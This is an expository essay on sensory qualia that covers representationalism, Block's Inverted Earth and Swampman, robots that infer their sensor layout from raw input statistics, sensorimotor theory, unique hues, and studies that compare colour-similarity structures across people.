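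Being poised is close to what Ned Block calls access consciousness, so Tye faces a difficult case in Block's superblindsighter, who knows what is in his blind region but does not see it. The patient's visual state affects his beliefs, so Tye would have to argue that it does so too indirectly, or that it lacks the detailed content of ordinary vision.

### Looking through an experience

The best-known argument for representationalism starts from introspection. In 1990, Gilbert Harman asked readers to look at a tree and then try to attend to intrinsic features of their visual experience. He predicted that they would find only features of the tree, including its position relative to them. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience, because people seem to see through their experience to its objects. Tye applies it to hallucination as well. Someone who hallucinates a round red patch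 on a white wall and then tries to examine her experience finds only the redness and roundness that she seems to see on the wall.

The argument needs two premises to get from this observation to the conclusion that experiences have no felt qualities beyond what they represent. The first is that we could find any such qualities by introspection, and the second is that we never do.

Block rejects the argument. He agrees that introspection does not present qualia *as* intrinsic, non-representational properties of experience, but he thinks we might still be aware of such properties. A child can hear middle C without knowing that it is middle C. Likewise, someone who sees blue knows by introspection what seeing blue is like, and if what it is like consists in an intrinsic property of her experience, she is aware of that property, whatever she takes it to be. Whether it consists in such a property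 is a theoretical question, which Block thinks we cannot answer by introspection. This seems right. The customer can learn by introspection that turquoise looks like a property of the paint, but to infer that there is nothing more to her experience, she needs a theory of what introspection can detect.

Block also offers counterexamples. In one, a short-sighted person who takes off her glasses can notice that her vision is blurred, but she does not see the tree in front of her as a blurry object. Tye replies that her vision carries different information here than when she looks at a painting of a blurry tree. Her vision of the painting represents fuzzy edges and where they lie, but when she looks at a real tree without her glasses, her vision fails to represent where the sharp edges are, except within broad limits. This is a good reply, and an information-flow model could express it, since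 blurred vision leaves more uncertainty about where the edges are.

Pain is harder to explain this way. A stabbing pain in the foot may well represent damage there, but it is also awful, and its awfulness does not seem to be another fact about the foot. Morphine can remove the distress and the desire for the pain to stop while leaving its sensory quality. William Lycan, another representationalist, accepts that what a pain represents is only part of how it feels, and he explains the rest by the pain's functional role.

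A further objection, from Adam Pautz, is that blue looks more like purple than like green, although blue surfaces reflect light more like green surfaces than purple ones. The resemblances between experienced colours match the underlying brain processes better than they match the surfaces, and for smells the mismatch between experienced quality and chemistry is even greater. A representationalist can answer that vision misrepresents how similar the colours are. But then an important part of how colours look would be an error about the world, and she would have to turn to the brain to explain why the error takes this form.

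### When the sky changes colour

Block (1990), in *Inverted Earth*, asks what happens when an agent's surroundings change but her experience seems not to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, he credits the example to Harman. Inverted Earth is a planet like ours, except that everything has the complementary colour, so the sky is yellow and grass is red. The inhabitants call the sky "blue" and grass "green", but in their language "blue" means yellow and "green" means red. One night, scientists put colour-inverting lenses into a sleeping woman's eyes and take her there. When she wakes, the lenses cancel out the planet's inverted colours, so the sky looks the way it always did and she notices nothing odd.

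At first she wrongly believes that the sky is blue. But she settles down among people who use "blue" for yellow things, and Block argues that in time her word and her belief come to be about yellow, as theirs are. Her visual state also comes to represent yellow, because the state that blue skies used to cause in her now normally goes with yellow skies. He concludes that what her experience represents has changed but what it is like has not, so the two are different.

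An account that relies on current input statistics has to specify when the change happens. Suppose she makes the journey at 30, lives to be 90, and looks at the sky equally often every year. By age 40, the sky has been blue 75% of the times she has looked at it in her life. That share falls to half by 60 and a third by 90. If we count only the previous twelve months, it falls from 100% when she leaves Earth to zero when she turns 31, because every sky she has seen that year was yellow. The statistics don't determine which period is the right one to use.

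Both ways of counting lead to odd results. With the short period, her experience of the sky changes from blue to yellow within a year of her arrival without her noticing. With the long one, Dretske's original definition implies that from her first morning there her visual state carries only the information that the sky is blue or yellow, and it is hard to imagine what a blue-or-yellow sky would look like. It also seems unlikely that her experience would change gradually from blue to yellow by way of green. Representationalists reply that a belief whose content shifts from blue to yellow does not pass through green either. That is true, but a belief might be partly about one colour and partly about another for a while, and it is unclear whether an experience could be.

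The lenses cancel out the planet's color inversion, so her sensor readings have the same statistics as before. An account based only on these readings, and not on the stimuli that cause them, would imply, as Block claims, that her experience stays the same. But it would have to explain, using only the readings, how the sky looks to her.

### Replies and their costs

Dretske, Lycan and Tye have defended the view that felt qualities depend partly on a person's surroundings, so two people with identical brains could have different experiences. A representationalist who takes this view can accept that the sky comes to look yellow to the traveller. Block objects that she remembers how the sky looked on her birthday last year and ten years earlier, and has good reason to think it looks the same now. But if the content of her experience has shifted, the content of her memories has too. When she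 thinks "the sky is as blue as it was thirty years ago", she now means that it looked yellow thirty years ago, which is false.

If this reply is right, her memory is about as unreliable as that of Chase, the coffee taster whose tastes may have drifted over six years. But Chase's drift would involve some change in his taste buds or brain, whereas the traveller's experience would change completely with no relevant change inside her, only because she had spent enough time under a different sky. The reply shows that her memory cannot refute representationalism, but gives no independent reason to believe that such a change occurs.

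Bartlett (2008), in *On the Correct Treatment of Inverted Earth*, complains that the two sides were never clear about who bears the burden of proof. Some representationalists hold that a state represents whatever it causally covaries with, and he argues that the case is a more serious problem for this view than even its critics suppose.

A representationalist can instead argue that evolution selected the traveller's visual state to indicate blue, and that moving to another planet does not change this function. Her state still represents blue and the sky still looks blue to her, so the content of her experience has not changed and Block's argument fails. On this view, however, she misperceives the colour of almost everything for the rest of her life, although she picks ripe fruit and obeys traffic lights as well as her neighbours do. If her beliefs adapt to the new planet, they will also stop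 matching her experience. She will see the sky as blue and believe that it is yellow, but feel no conflict. *Inverted earth* (2009), a lecture handout, discusses the idea that perceptual content explains the content of some beliefs and the meaning of some words. If it does, her colour beliefs might also stay the same.

The more serious objection comes from another thought experiment. In 1986, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a log in a swamp and the chemicals happen to form a molecule-by-molecule replica of a human being. Swampman could walk into the paint shop, stop at the turquoise patch and praise it in the same words as the customer. But he has no ancestors, so natural selection has given none of his states a function. If felt qualities require evolved functions, there is nothing it is like for him to look at the paint. As Tye says, many philosophers find this very hard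 to believe.

The theory implies that two agents could be physically alike and in identical surroundings, yet one could have a full range of experiences and the other none, purely because of what happened before either existed. A defender of functions could say that intuitions about a creature as improbable as the one in this example count for little, but the example only illustrates what the theory already implies.

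Swampman is less of a problem for Dretske's earlier theory. The reading of a working thermometer assembled by lightning would depend on the temperature from the first moment, and Swampman's visual states depend on colours in the same lawful way. But if present dependence is what matters, the traveller's visual state on Inverted Earth now carries information about yellow. A representationalist who relies on present connections can therefore say that Swampman has experiences, but has to accept that the traveller's experience changes unnoticed. Relying on evolutionary history instead avoids that change, but means denying that Swampman experiences anything.

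Some representationalists avoid both results by making the relevant content depend only on what is inside the subject. The traveller's experience then stays the same, and Swampman's matches that of the person he replicates. David Chalmers defends a theory of this type, in which the content of an experience includes the way it presents an object but not the object itself. On such a theory, qualia are no longer information about the surroundings. Chalmers also holds that experiences represent in a phenomenal manner that no functional account can capture. His version therefore uses phenomenal character to explain what experiences represent, whereas Dretske hoped to explain phenomenal character in terms of information.

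## Can an agent's sensory qualities be recovered from the statistics of its inputs?

If the traveller's experience stays the same on Inverted Earth, as her sensor readings do, the character of that experience may lie in the readings rather than in whatever causes them. But a signal from the eye is not labelled as visual, as coming from the left of the scene or as concerning colour. An agent that started with only the signals would have to work from how each one varies and how it varies with the others.

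### A robot that does not know its own sensors

*Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors* (Pierce and Kuipers, 1997) describes how a simulated robot that taught itself to follow walls first worked out the layout of its sensors, without being told what they measured. As it wandered around a room, it sent a learning program 29 numbers ten times a second. Twenty-four came from a ring of distance sensors, one of which was broken and always gave 0.2. One was the battery voltage, and the other four made up a compass. For every pair of sensors, the program averaged the difference between their readings over time and compared the share of time each spent at each value. Two sensors counted as similar if, on both measures, the difference between them was less than twice the difference between each sensor and its closest match. Adjacent distance sensors passed this test, but sensors on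 opposite sides of the ring did not, because they pointed at different walls. The program therefore also grouped A with C if both were similar to B. After five minutes, all 23 working distance sensors were in one group, while the broken sensor, the battery and the four compass sensors were each in a group of their own.

To find the layout of the group, the program treated the average difference between two sensors' readings as a distance in space and looked for positions that fitted all 253 distances. A good fit for 23 sensors could take up to 22 dimensions, but the first two accounted for most of the variation, so the program kept those and adjusted the points to fit the distances as closely as possible. The result was a ring with a gap where the broken sensor belonged. With another simulated robot, whose 25 light sensors pointed down at a photograph of the Oregon coast, the same procedure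 recovered a 5 × 5 grid.

Nobody told the program that the sensors lay in two dimensions, but the method depends on some helpful conditions. Neighbouring sensors had to give similar readings, nothing in the room moved except the robot, and the sensors had no noise. Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, later wrote that the experiment had solved "a very restricted version" of the problem. (The SSH is Kuipers's scheme for how a robot builds up a map.)

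### Distance in bits

Suppose someone wires one light sensor backwards, so that it reads low whenever its neighbour reads high. The average difference between the two is large, and Pierce and Kuipers's program would treat them as unrelated, although anyone who knows one reading can work out the other. Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani, in *From Unknown Sensors and Actuators to Actions Grounded in Sensorimotor Perceptions*, avoid this by measuring the information distance between two sensors X and Y:

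d(X,Y) = H(X|Y) + H(Y|X)

The information distance between two sensors is the sum of their two conditional entropies, so, unlike mutual information, it measures what the sensors do not share. If two sensors each read 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree 90% of the time, knowing either reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, so the sensors are 0.94 bits apart. If they are independent, knowing one reading leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the other, and the distance is 2 bits.

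| How often the sensors agree | Average difference | Information distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 bits |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.94 bits |
| 50% (independent) | 0.5 | 2 bits |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.94 bits |
| 0% (wired backwards) | 1 | 0 bits |

Information distance behaves like distance in space. It is the same in both directions, and the distance between two sensors is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. It is zero when each sensor's reading determines the other's, even if the two sensors encode their readings differently.

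The distance measure can also make independent sensors look closely related if they rarely fire. Two independent sensors that each fire only 1% of the time are just 0.16 bits apart. Olsson and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting each sensor's readings into ten bins and adjusting the boundaries so that each bin receives about the same number of readings, which gives all the sensors similar entropies.

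The researchers tested the method on an AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony, which sat in front of two cluttered desks and moved its head. They shrank its camera image to 10 × 10 pixels and treated each pixel as a sensor in an unknown position. They then scaled each map and the true layout to the same size and averaged the error in the distances between sensors. Random maps had an average error of about 0.52. The reconstructed maps had average errors of 0.05 for the full square, 0.06 for a circle of pixels and 0.08 for a cross.

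The map of the cross came out as a mirror image, rotated by about 245 degrees. The distances do not determine the map's orientation, but the robot did not need the correct orientation to detect motion. It tried out head movements and learned how each one shifted the image on its map. It could then recognise which of eight directions a projected picture was moving in, and was right about three-quarters of the time from two frames and more than 90% from ten.

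Olsson and colleagues also gave each pixel separate red, green and blue sensors, 300 in all. The map put each pixel's three sensors close together because their readings usually rose and fell together. This helps a robot work out where things are, but the strongest relations in the data were spatial, and the differences between colours hardly showed.

The map also depends on the robot's surroundings. In an earlier experiment, a robot saw only vertical contours, so all the sensors in a column gave the same reading. The map collapsed each column to a point because nothing in the robot's inputs showed that those sensors were in different places. The map spread out again once the robot saw an ordinary environment. Kittens that see only one orientation early in life develop more neurons for that orientation, but unlike the robot, they do not readily recover.

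### What movement adds

*A Sensorimotor Perspective on Grounding the Semantic of Simple Visual Features* (Laflaquière, 2018) argues that the statistics of passively received inputs leave out what an input means to the agent. Suppose each cell in an artificial eye has its own code for brightness. A blank wall then produces a list of unrelated numbers, which looks no more uniform to the agent than a random pattern. The agent may notice that this list is common, but it can't tell from the frequency alone what is special about it.

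The agent can find out by moving. In front of a blank wall, no small movement of the eye changes the readings. In front of a straight edge, movements along the edge change nothing, but movements across it do. Most other patterns change whichever way the eye moves. Laflaquière writes the readings s as a function of the movement m and the visual input ε:

s = φ_ε(m)

A movement m leaves the readings unchanged if φ_ε(m) = φ_ε(0). For small movements, φ_ε is roughly linear, so the agent can count the independent directions of movement that change the readings. There are none for a blank wall, one for an edge and two for a more complicated pattern. In simulations with 25 randomly placed cells, Laflaquière's agent made 1,000 movements in front of each of 2,000 smooth gradients and correctly found the direction in which each gradient was constant. The result does not depend on how the cells encode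 brightness, and two edges of different colours count as the same kind of feature if they have the same orientation.

This work draws on the theory of experience in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), by the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë. They argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world rather than building an internal picture of it. It depends on a practical mastery of "sensorimotor contingencies", the laws that govern how sensory inputs change as the perceiver moves. When someone walks forward, the image on her retina expands, and when she shuts her eyes, it disappears. Sound follows different laws, since it gets louder as she approaches its source but doesn't stop when she closes her eyes. O'Regan and Noë hold that seeing feels different from hearing because these laws differ, not because the signals reach different parts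 of the brain.

Part of their evidence comes from sensory substitution. A camera can drive a grid of vibrating pins on a blind person's skin, and users who move the camera themselves learn to locate objects in front of them rather than on their skin. This fits the theory, because the vibrations follow some of the laws of vision. But users can still feel the tickling if they attend to it, so the new laws do not simply replace one quality with another.

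### Four special colours

Differences between the senses are fairly easy for this theory to explain, because seeing and hearing obey very different laws. Red and green are harder, because they obey much the same laws when the eyes move. Philipona and O'Regan (2006), in *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities*, looked for a difference in how surfaces reflect light.

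Most people can pick out a yellow that is neither reddish nor greenish, and likewise a pure red, green and blue. Psychologists call these four the unique hues. Orange, by contrast, looks like a mixture of red and yellow. The unique hues do not correspond to any known mechanism in the visual system.

The human eye has three types of cone, which respond most strongly to long (L), middle (M) and short (S) wavelengths. We can therefore describe the light falling on a surface by three cone responses, u, and the light coming off it by three more, v. Philipona and O'Regan calculated that for any natural light, the two are related almost exactly by

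v = A u

where A is a 3 × 3 table of numbers that belongs to the surface. For most surfaces, there are three mixtures of incoming light that the surface only dims, without changing the mixture. The mixtures are the eigenvectors of A, and the fraction of each that comes back is its eigenvalue. A grey surface that returned 40% of everything would have the eigenvalues 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If a surface had 0.5, 0.02 and 0.01, almost all the light coming off it would be one mixture, so the reflected light would vary along a single line however the illumination changed. Mathematicians call a table with a zero eigenvalue singular, and this surface comes close.

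Philipona and O'Regan ranked a standard set of paint chips by how close to singular they were and compared the ranking with the World Color Survey, in which about 2,640 speakers of 110 languages picked the best example of each of their basic colour words. The four peaks in the ranking fell close to the chips that people most often chose for red, yellow, green and blue. In *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities* (2015), Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan suggest that this match may arise because these colours serve as reference points for recognising the others. They could do so because light from a nearly singular surface changes in fewer ways as the illumination changes.

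Johnson and Wright, in *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, object to each step. They point out that the three mixtures differ from one surface to the next, so the analysis measures every chip on its own scale, and that any set of three numbers contains zeros if we choose the right axes. They compare this to a baker who claims to have made a cake from one ingredient, which is a fixed mixture of all the usual ones. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because whether a table is singular does not depend on the choice of axes, and a grey surface has no zeros whichever axes we choose. Witzel and colleagues recount that a 2012 follow-up also described the reflected light with three new sensors, and that the surfaces with the special colours excited fewer than three of them.

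Johnson and Wright also object that the ranking uses the ratios between eigenvalues and ignores their size, so a surface with three equally tiny eigenvalues counts as less singular than one with eigenvalues of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. But that ordering seems right if the aim is to find surfaces that reflect one mixture more strongly than another, since a very dark grey reflects them all equally weakly.

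Johnson and Wright's criticism of the fit is harder to answer. The most singular blue chip is two steps of hue and two of lightness away from the chip that speakers most often chose. Only 38 of the 110 languages have basic words for all four colours, and many have one word that covers both green and blue. For each of the four colours, fewer than 30% of the speakers chose the most popular chip. Philipona and O'Regan compared the two patterns by eye and gave no measure of how well the patterns agree. In *Reply to Johnson and Wright* (2008), they stood by their conclusion and called the match a striking coincidence.

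Witzel and colleagues then varied the lights, sensors and surfaces. The match held under a wide range of lights, and even with sensors fundamentally unlike human cones, but it depended heavily on the surfaces. If the theory is right, an animal with quite different eyes might pick out much the same special surfaces. But Malkoc, Kay and Webster (2005) found that people differ as much over which light is a pure blue or green as over which is a balanced blue-green, and that a person's choice for one colour does little to predict her choices for others. These differences between people are harder to explain if the special colours come from surfaces that everyone sees and the details of the eye hardly matter.

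### Frequencies and costs

Fuhui Long, Zhiyong Yang and Dale Purves took a more directly statistical approach in *Spectral statistics in natural scenes predict hue, saturation, and brightness* (2006). They measured how the physical properties of light vary together in 1,600 photographs of natural scenes. They assumed that how a colour looks depends on the stimulus's rank among all those that people have met in similar circumstances. A stimulus that is more intense than 30% of comparable stimuli has a rank of 30%.

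Ranking stretches the common part of the range and squeezes the rest. A small increase in the intensity of a common, middling light might raise its rank from 30% to 50%, while the same increase in a rare, very bright light might raise its rank by one percentage point, so the first increase should look much larger. Long and her colleagues used such ranks to predict the main curves from a century of colour experiments, including the one showing the smallest change in wavelength people can detect at each point in the spectrum.

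This is an impressive range of results from one assumption, but they may have another explanation. Olsson's robot also ranks its inputs when it adjusts its bins to fill equally often, and neurons in the fly's eye do something similar with contrast. Any system with a limited number of distinguishable responses can send more information if it uses them all equally often. The curves might therefore reflect efficient coding in the nervous system rather than a link between rank and experience. Photographs also only roughly represent what reaches the eye, since people do not look at every part of a scene equally.

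Chris Sims started from economy in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018). The law in the title comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. In data from both people and pigeons, he had found that the tendency to treat one stimulus like another falls off exponentially with the distance between them in a psychological space. Sims considered a perceiver that can handle only so much information and wants its mistakes to cost as little as possible. Such a perceiver should take stimulus x for stimulus y with probability

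p(y|x) = p(y) e^(−βL(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here L(x,y) is the cost of taking x for y, β is larger the more information the perceiver can handle, p(y) is how often it gives the response y, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shepard measured generalisation by comparing confusions with correct responses:

G(x,y) = √[ p(y|x) p(x|y) / ( p(x|x) p(y|y) ) ]

Substituting the first formula into the second cancels every p(y) and Z(x). When L is zero for correct responses and is the same for mistaking x for y as for mistaking y for x, G is e^(−βL(x,y)), an exponential function of L.

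The sensor of the agent with the three coloured lights misread 20% of red lights and 20% of orange ones. An efficient sensor could make the same total number of mistakes on warm lights by mistaking 47% of orange lights for red and 7% of red lights for orange, since red is the safer guess. It would need 0.15 bits per light to separate red from orange, compared with 0.19 for the original sensor. G is 0.25 for both sensors, even though they confuse the colours in very different patterns.

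The frequencies of the lights affect which mistakes the sensor makes but not the measure of similarity, which depends only on β and the costs. If confusing red with orange were deadly, the measure would place them far apart, however often each appeared. The shape of the curve also depends on the costs. It is exponential, matching Shepard's law, if cost rises in proportion to distance, but bell-shaped if cost rises with the square of distance. So Sims's account does not recover similarity from input statistics alone, because it also requires the cost of each mistake to the agent.

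### Changing the inputs

If an agent's sensory qualities depend on its history of inputs, changing the inputs should change the qualities. In a drastic test of this idea, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported that the auditory cortex of these animals developed cells tuned to the orientation of lines, arranged in a map like the one in normal visual cortex but less orderly.

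Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested how ferrets used this input in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000). They rewired one side of each ferret's brain and used the normal side to train the animals to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When they flashed a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. The ferrets could also tell fine stripes from coarse ones with the rewired side, though less sharply than with normal vision.

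The experiment is strong evidence that a patch of cortex can serve more than one sense, but weaker evidence about experience. The ferrets had only two options, so their choice shows that the new signal was more like their other lights than like a sound. It doesn't show that the two kinds of light looked the same to them. The surgery also changed more than the statistics of the input, because it connected the auditory cortex to an eye, which itself does a good deal of processing.

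Adult humans show a milder effect. People with normal colour vision differ several-fold in their ratio of L cones to M cones, yet they mostly agree to within a few nanometres about which wavelength looks pure yellow. *Color perception is mediated by a plastic neural mechanism that is adjustable in adults* (Neitz, Carroll and colleagues, 2002) proposes that the visual system corrects for its own cones by treating the average light it receives as neutral between red and green. Participants spent hours a day in altered colours, for example by wearing tinted filters. Over several days, the wavelength that looked pure yellow to them shifted, and the shift lasted for days after the exposure ended.

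This is good evidence that recent input statistics help determine which light produces which experience, but it doesn't show that they determine the experience itself. Before and after the shift, participants were looking for a yellow with no red or green in it, and as far as anyone can tell, they found the same yellow at a different wavelength.

*Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that produced a signal the participants' visual systems had never received before. The sensitivities of the three cone types overlap so much that no ordinary light excites only the M cones. The researchers mapped the cones in a small area of each participant's retina, tracked the eye's movements and aimed tiny doses of laser light at only the M cones. The five participants saw an unusually intense blue-green, which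 the researchers named "olo". Participants had to add white to olo before it matched the purest teal light available. When the researchers deliberately jittered the laser so that it missed its targets, the effect vanished. The vision scientist John Barbur objected that olo is a more saturated green and not a new colour, but in either case normal light cannot produce it.

The participants had never received this signal before, but they immediately saw a definite colour, so experiencing a quality does not require past samples of it. A theory based purely on ranks struggles to explain how olo looks, because pure teal light is already more saturated than almost anything in a natural scene, so both should rank near 100% and look much the same. A theory based on a space of colours does better because it can place olo further out in the direction of teal. But the experiment does not show how much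 of that space comes from experience and how much from wiring the participants were born with.

### Relations and feelings

These methods recover three kinds of structure. Ranking gives an order from less to more intense. Information distance and confusions give distances, which a psychologist can check against the similarity judgements of people or, more recently, of language models. Scaling gives the number of dimensions, such as the two dimensions of a retina. Relabelling changes none of the three, just as the robot's map worked equally well as a mirror image.

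A natural objection is that relations between inputs do not by themselves amount to a feeling. Barometers near each other rise and fall together, so a meteorologist could recover a rough map of France by calculating the information distances between barometers across the country. Nobody would conclude from this that France has experiences. The same calculation on signals from an eye gives the same kind of result, so something else would have to explain why the relations between the eye's signals come with experience and those between the barometers' readings do not.

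O'Regan denies that anything further is missing. He compares experience to the softness of a sponge, which consists in how the sponge gives way when someone presses it. Softness isn't a substance inside the sponge or a sensation that arises at some moment during a squeeze. He thinks the feel of red likewise consists in how things change as a person interacts with a red surface, and that it is a mistake to look for a place in the brain that generates the feel. The barometers have no such feel because they do not interact with anything.

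He also tries to explain why seeing feels like something when regulating blood pressure does not. His answer is that sensory inputs are rich, change when the person moves, also change in ways she cannot control, and can seize her attention, as a flash or a bang does. Kuipers similarly says that pain is insistent because its biological purpose is to draw attention to a threat.

O'Regan's account explains well why the senses differ from one another and from thought, but it is weaker on particular colours. According to Philipona and O'Regan's figures, red, green and blue surfaces all reflect light that varies along roughly a single line, and the eigenvalues for green and blue are identical after rounding. The measure can therefore distinguish these colours from the rest but not from each other. The lines point in different directions, so red and green still obey different laws. But O'Regan would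 have to explain why one direction looks red and the other green, and it is hard to see how the sponge example helps. Someone who accepts Block's distinction between experience and access can also reply that a system might have every feature on O'Regan's list, and so have access to its inputs in the relevant way, without experiencing anything.

Dreams are a problem even for someone who accepts the sponge example. A person asleep in a dark room can dream of a red door, with no door to walk towards and no surface changing the light. If the feel of red consists in interacting with red things, she should not experience it. Defenders of the theory answer that perceivers need mastery of the laws, which a sleeper keeps, and that dreams are unstable because no outside world keeps the details constant. For example, a line of text in a dream often changes when the dreamer rereads it.

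Dreams are unstable, but the door can look red for as long as the dream lasts. If mastery is enough to make it look red, the sleeper's experience depends on a brain state that prepares her for how red things would behave. Her past encounters with red things then matter because they produced that state, which something else could in principle have produced.

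## Do similarity judgements show what an experience is like?

Pierce and Kuipers's robot had to work out which of its sensors were alike from their signals alone, whereas people can say which of their experiences are alike. Someone who cannot describe turquoise can still say that it looks more like blue than orange. With enough of these comparisons, a psychologist can draw a quality space, a map of sensory qualities in which distance stands for dissimilarity.

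The philosopher Austen Clark identifies a sensory quality by its position in such a space, and that position depends on what the subject can tell apart. Two shades that look identical side by side still have different positions if a third shade matches one but not the other. David Rosenthal also builds the space from the differences people can detect, but he thinks a state that lets someone tell red from green has a mental quality even if she is unaware of being in that state. On his view, the space accounts for how red differs from green, and a separate theory has to explain why we are conscious of either.

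Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, built maps of 93 colours. Participants saw two coloured circles for a quarter of a second and then rated how different they looked, in most cases on a scale from 0 (most similar) to 7 (most different). The 4,371 possible pairs, including each colour paired with itself, were too many for one sitting, so each person rated at most 162 and the researchers pooled the results.

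Suppose a group of people rate red and orange 2 apart, red and blue 6 apart, and orange and blue 7 apart. As with the robot's sensors, a computer program looks for positions whose distances fit these numbers, and here they form a triangle. The program for the 93 colours could use up to 20 dimensions, with a penalty to discourage using more than the ratings required.

### Knowing a thing by its relations

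These maps belong to the Qualia Structure programme, led by the neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya and his colleagues. The researchers use "qualia" in the broad sense and leave open whether any part of a quale is private or intrinsic. They estimate the relations between one person's experiences and then compare the resulting structure with another person's.

Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) describe the reasoning behind this method in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* It draws on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them, called arrows. A theorem called the Yoneda lemma implies that an object's relations to all the objects in its category characterise it up to isomorphism, so objects with the same relations are interchangeable within the category. For example, we can draw an arrow from one whole number to another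 whenever the first divides the second. The arrows into 6 come from 1, 2, 3 and 6, and no other number has arrows from exactly those four, so we can identify 6 from its relations alone.

*Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that defines the redness of red by its relations to other colour experiences. For example, the redness of red is more similar to the orangeness of orange than to the blueness of blue.

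The lemma is a theorem, but applying it to experience assumes that experiences form a category and that their relations include everything there is to know about them. In the example of the numbers, the arrows also identify 6 only for someone who already knows which of the other numbers is which. If we exchange 2 and 3 wherever they occur as factors, 2 changes places with 3, 4 with 9, and 12 with 18, but the pattern of arrows stays the same. Someone who saw the arrows without the numerals therefore could not tell 2 from 3. Similarly, red's relations might identify it for someone who already knows which experiences are orange and blue, without determining which experiences fill the map as a whole.

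### Matching maps without the colour names

Kawakita and colleagues wanted to find out whether one person's red corresponds to another's, so they ignored the names of the colours and looked for the way of laying one person's map over the other's that fitted best. Researchers usually assume that the two reds correspond when they compare maps, and then check whether both people find the same pairs of colours similar.

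Suppose a second group's map has three unlabelled points, with p and q 7 apart, p and r 2 apart, and q and r 6 apart. There are six ways to pair these points with the first group's red, orange and blue. To score a pairing, we add up the squared differences between corresponding distances in the two maps. Pairing red with r, orange with p and blue with q scores 0, a perfect fit. Swapping red and orange scores 2, and the other four pairings score between 32 and 50.

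For 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ pairings, far too many to try. Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport makes the search manageable by allowing partial matches. Optimal transport is the problem of moving piles of sand to new places at the lowest cost. Here every colour in one map is a pile of the same size, and Γᵢₖ is the amount of sand that goes from colour i to point k in the other map. The method looks for the plan Γ that minimises

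Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j in one map, D′ₖₗ is the distance between points k and l in the other, and the sum runs over i, j, k and l. The sum is larger when a plan sends two similar colours to points that are far apart. The formula never uses a distance between a colour in one map and a point in the other, so we don't have to assume in advance that any colour corresponds to a particular point. For a one-to-one pairing, the sum equals the score from the small example multiplied by a constant.

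The search can settle on a plan that no small change would improve, even though a very different plan would be better. The researchers therefore ran it 200 times for each pair of maps and kept the best-scoring plan. They looked at the names only after choosing the plan, and then counted how many colours it had matched with themselves.

They had usable ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had some form of red–green colour blindness. For each comparison they drew two groups of 128 at random and built a map for each group, and they repeated this 20 times. The averages were:

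| Groups compared | Best match is the same colour | Same colour is among the five best matches |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

In the small example, exchanging red and orange worsens the match so little that slight errors in the ratings could make the wrong pairing look better. With 93 colours, many of them similar, some mistakes of this kind are likely even if both groups see the colours in the same way. The 51% therefore doesn't mean that two groups of typical viewers agree about only half of the colours.

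The 3.8% also doesn't measure how different colour-blind people's experiences are. Their maps resembled the typical ones overall, but placed reddish and greenish colours close together. In the researchers' simulations, equally correlated pairs of maps could give matches ranging from almost perfect to no better than chance. A local difference between two maps can make a wrong alignment fit best, which mismatches nearly every colour.

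Success among typical viewers depends on colour space being somewhat asymmetrical, since the method could not have chosen between two pairings that fitted equally well. But this success doesn't show that typical viewers have the same experiences. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Allen considers the possibility that two people's colour experiences differ systematically while the relations among each person's experiences are the same. If two people share a structure but red looks different to them, every other colour must look different to them too. Kawakita and colleagues accept that a match is necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. They also conjecture that people whose structures fail to match must have different experiences. This may be true if the structures are those of the experiences themselves, but two people could see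 colours alike and still rate their similarity differently.

### What goes into a rating

In *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children*, Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) used similarity ratings to compare children, some as young as three, with adults. They concluded that the children's structures were similar to the adults', but that colour categories and the distinction between warm and cool colours changed subtly with age.

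Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, showed that noise in children's answers could explain these changes. They simulated each child by adding noise to an adult's ratings, including random answers to 20% of the pairs for a three-year-old and 5% for a twelve-year-old. This reproduced the reported changes. Ratings ran from 1 to 4, and noise at the end of a scale can push an average in only one direction. Suppose that every adult gives some pair a 1 and that children see it the same way. A three-year-old who answers at random 20% of the time will average 1.3, and a twelve-year-old who does so 5% of the time will average 1.08, so children's view of the pair will seem to change as they grow up.

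The simulation removes the evidence for change with age, though it doesn't prove that nothing changes. It doesn't weaken the main conclusion, because if younger children's ratings are only noisier, the way they see colours may be even closer to adults' than the raw ratings suggest.

Bosten and Franklin also object that the ratings can't isolate anything specific to qualia. The visual system represents colour at many stages, starting with the cones, and models of these early signals already account well for similarity ratings. A structuralist might answer that early signals also help to determine how colours look, so ratings could depend on both the signals and the looks. But this doesn't solve the problem that Dennett raised with Chase, the coffee taster. A rating depends on how two colours look and on how the person judges those looks, and we can't separate the two from the rating alone.

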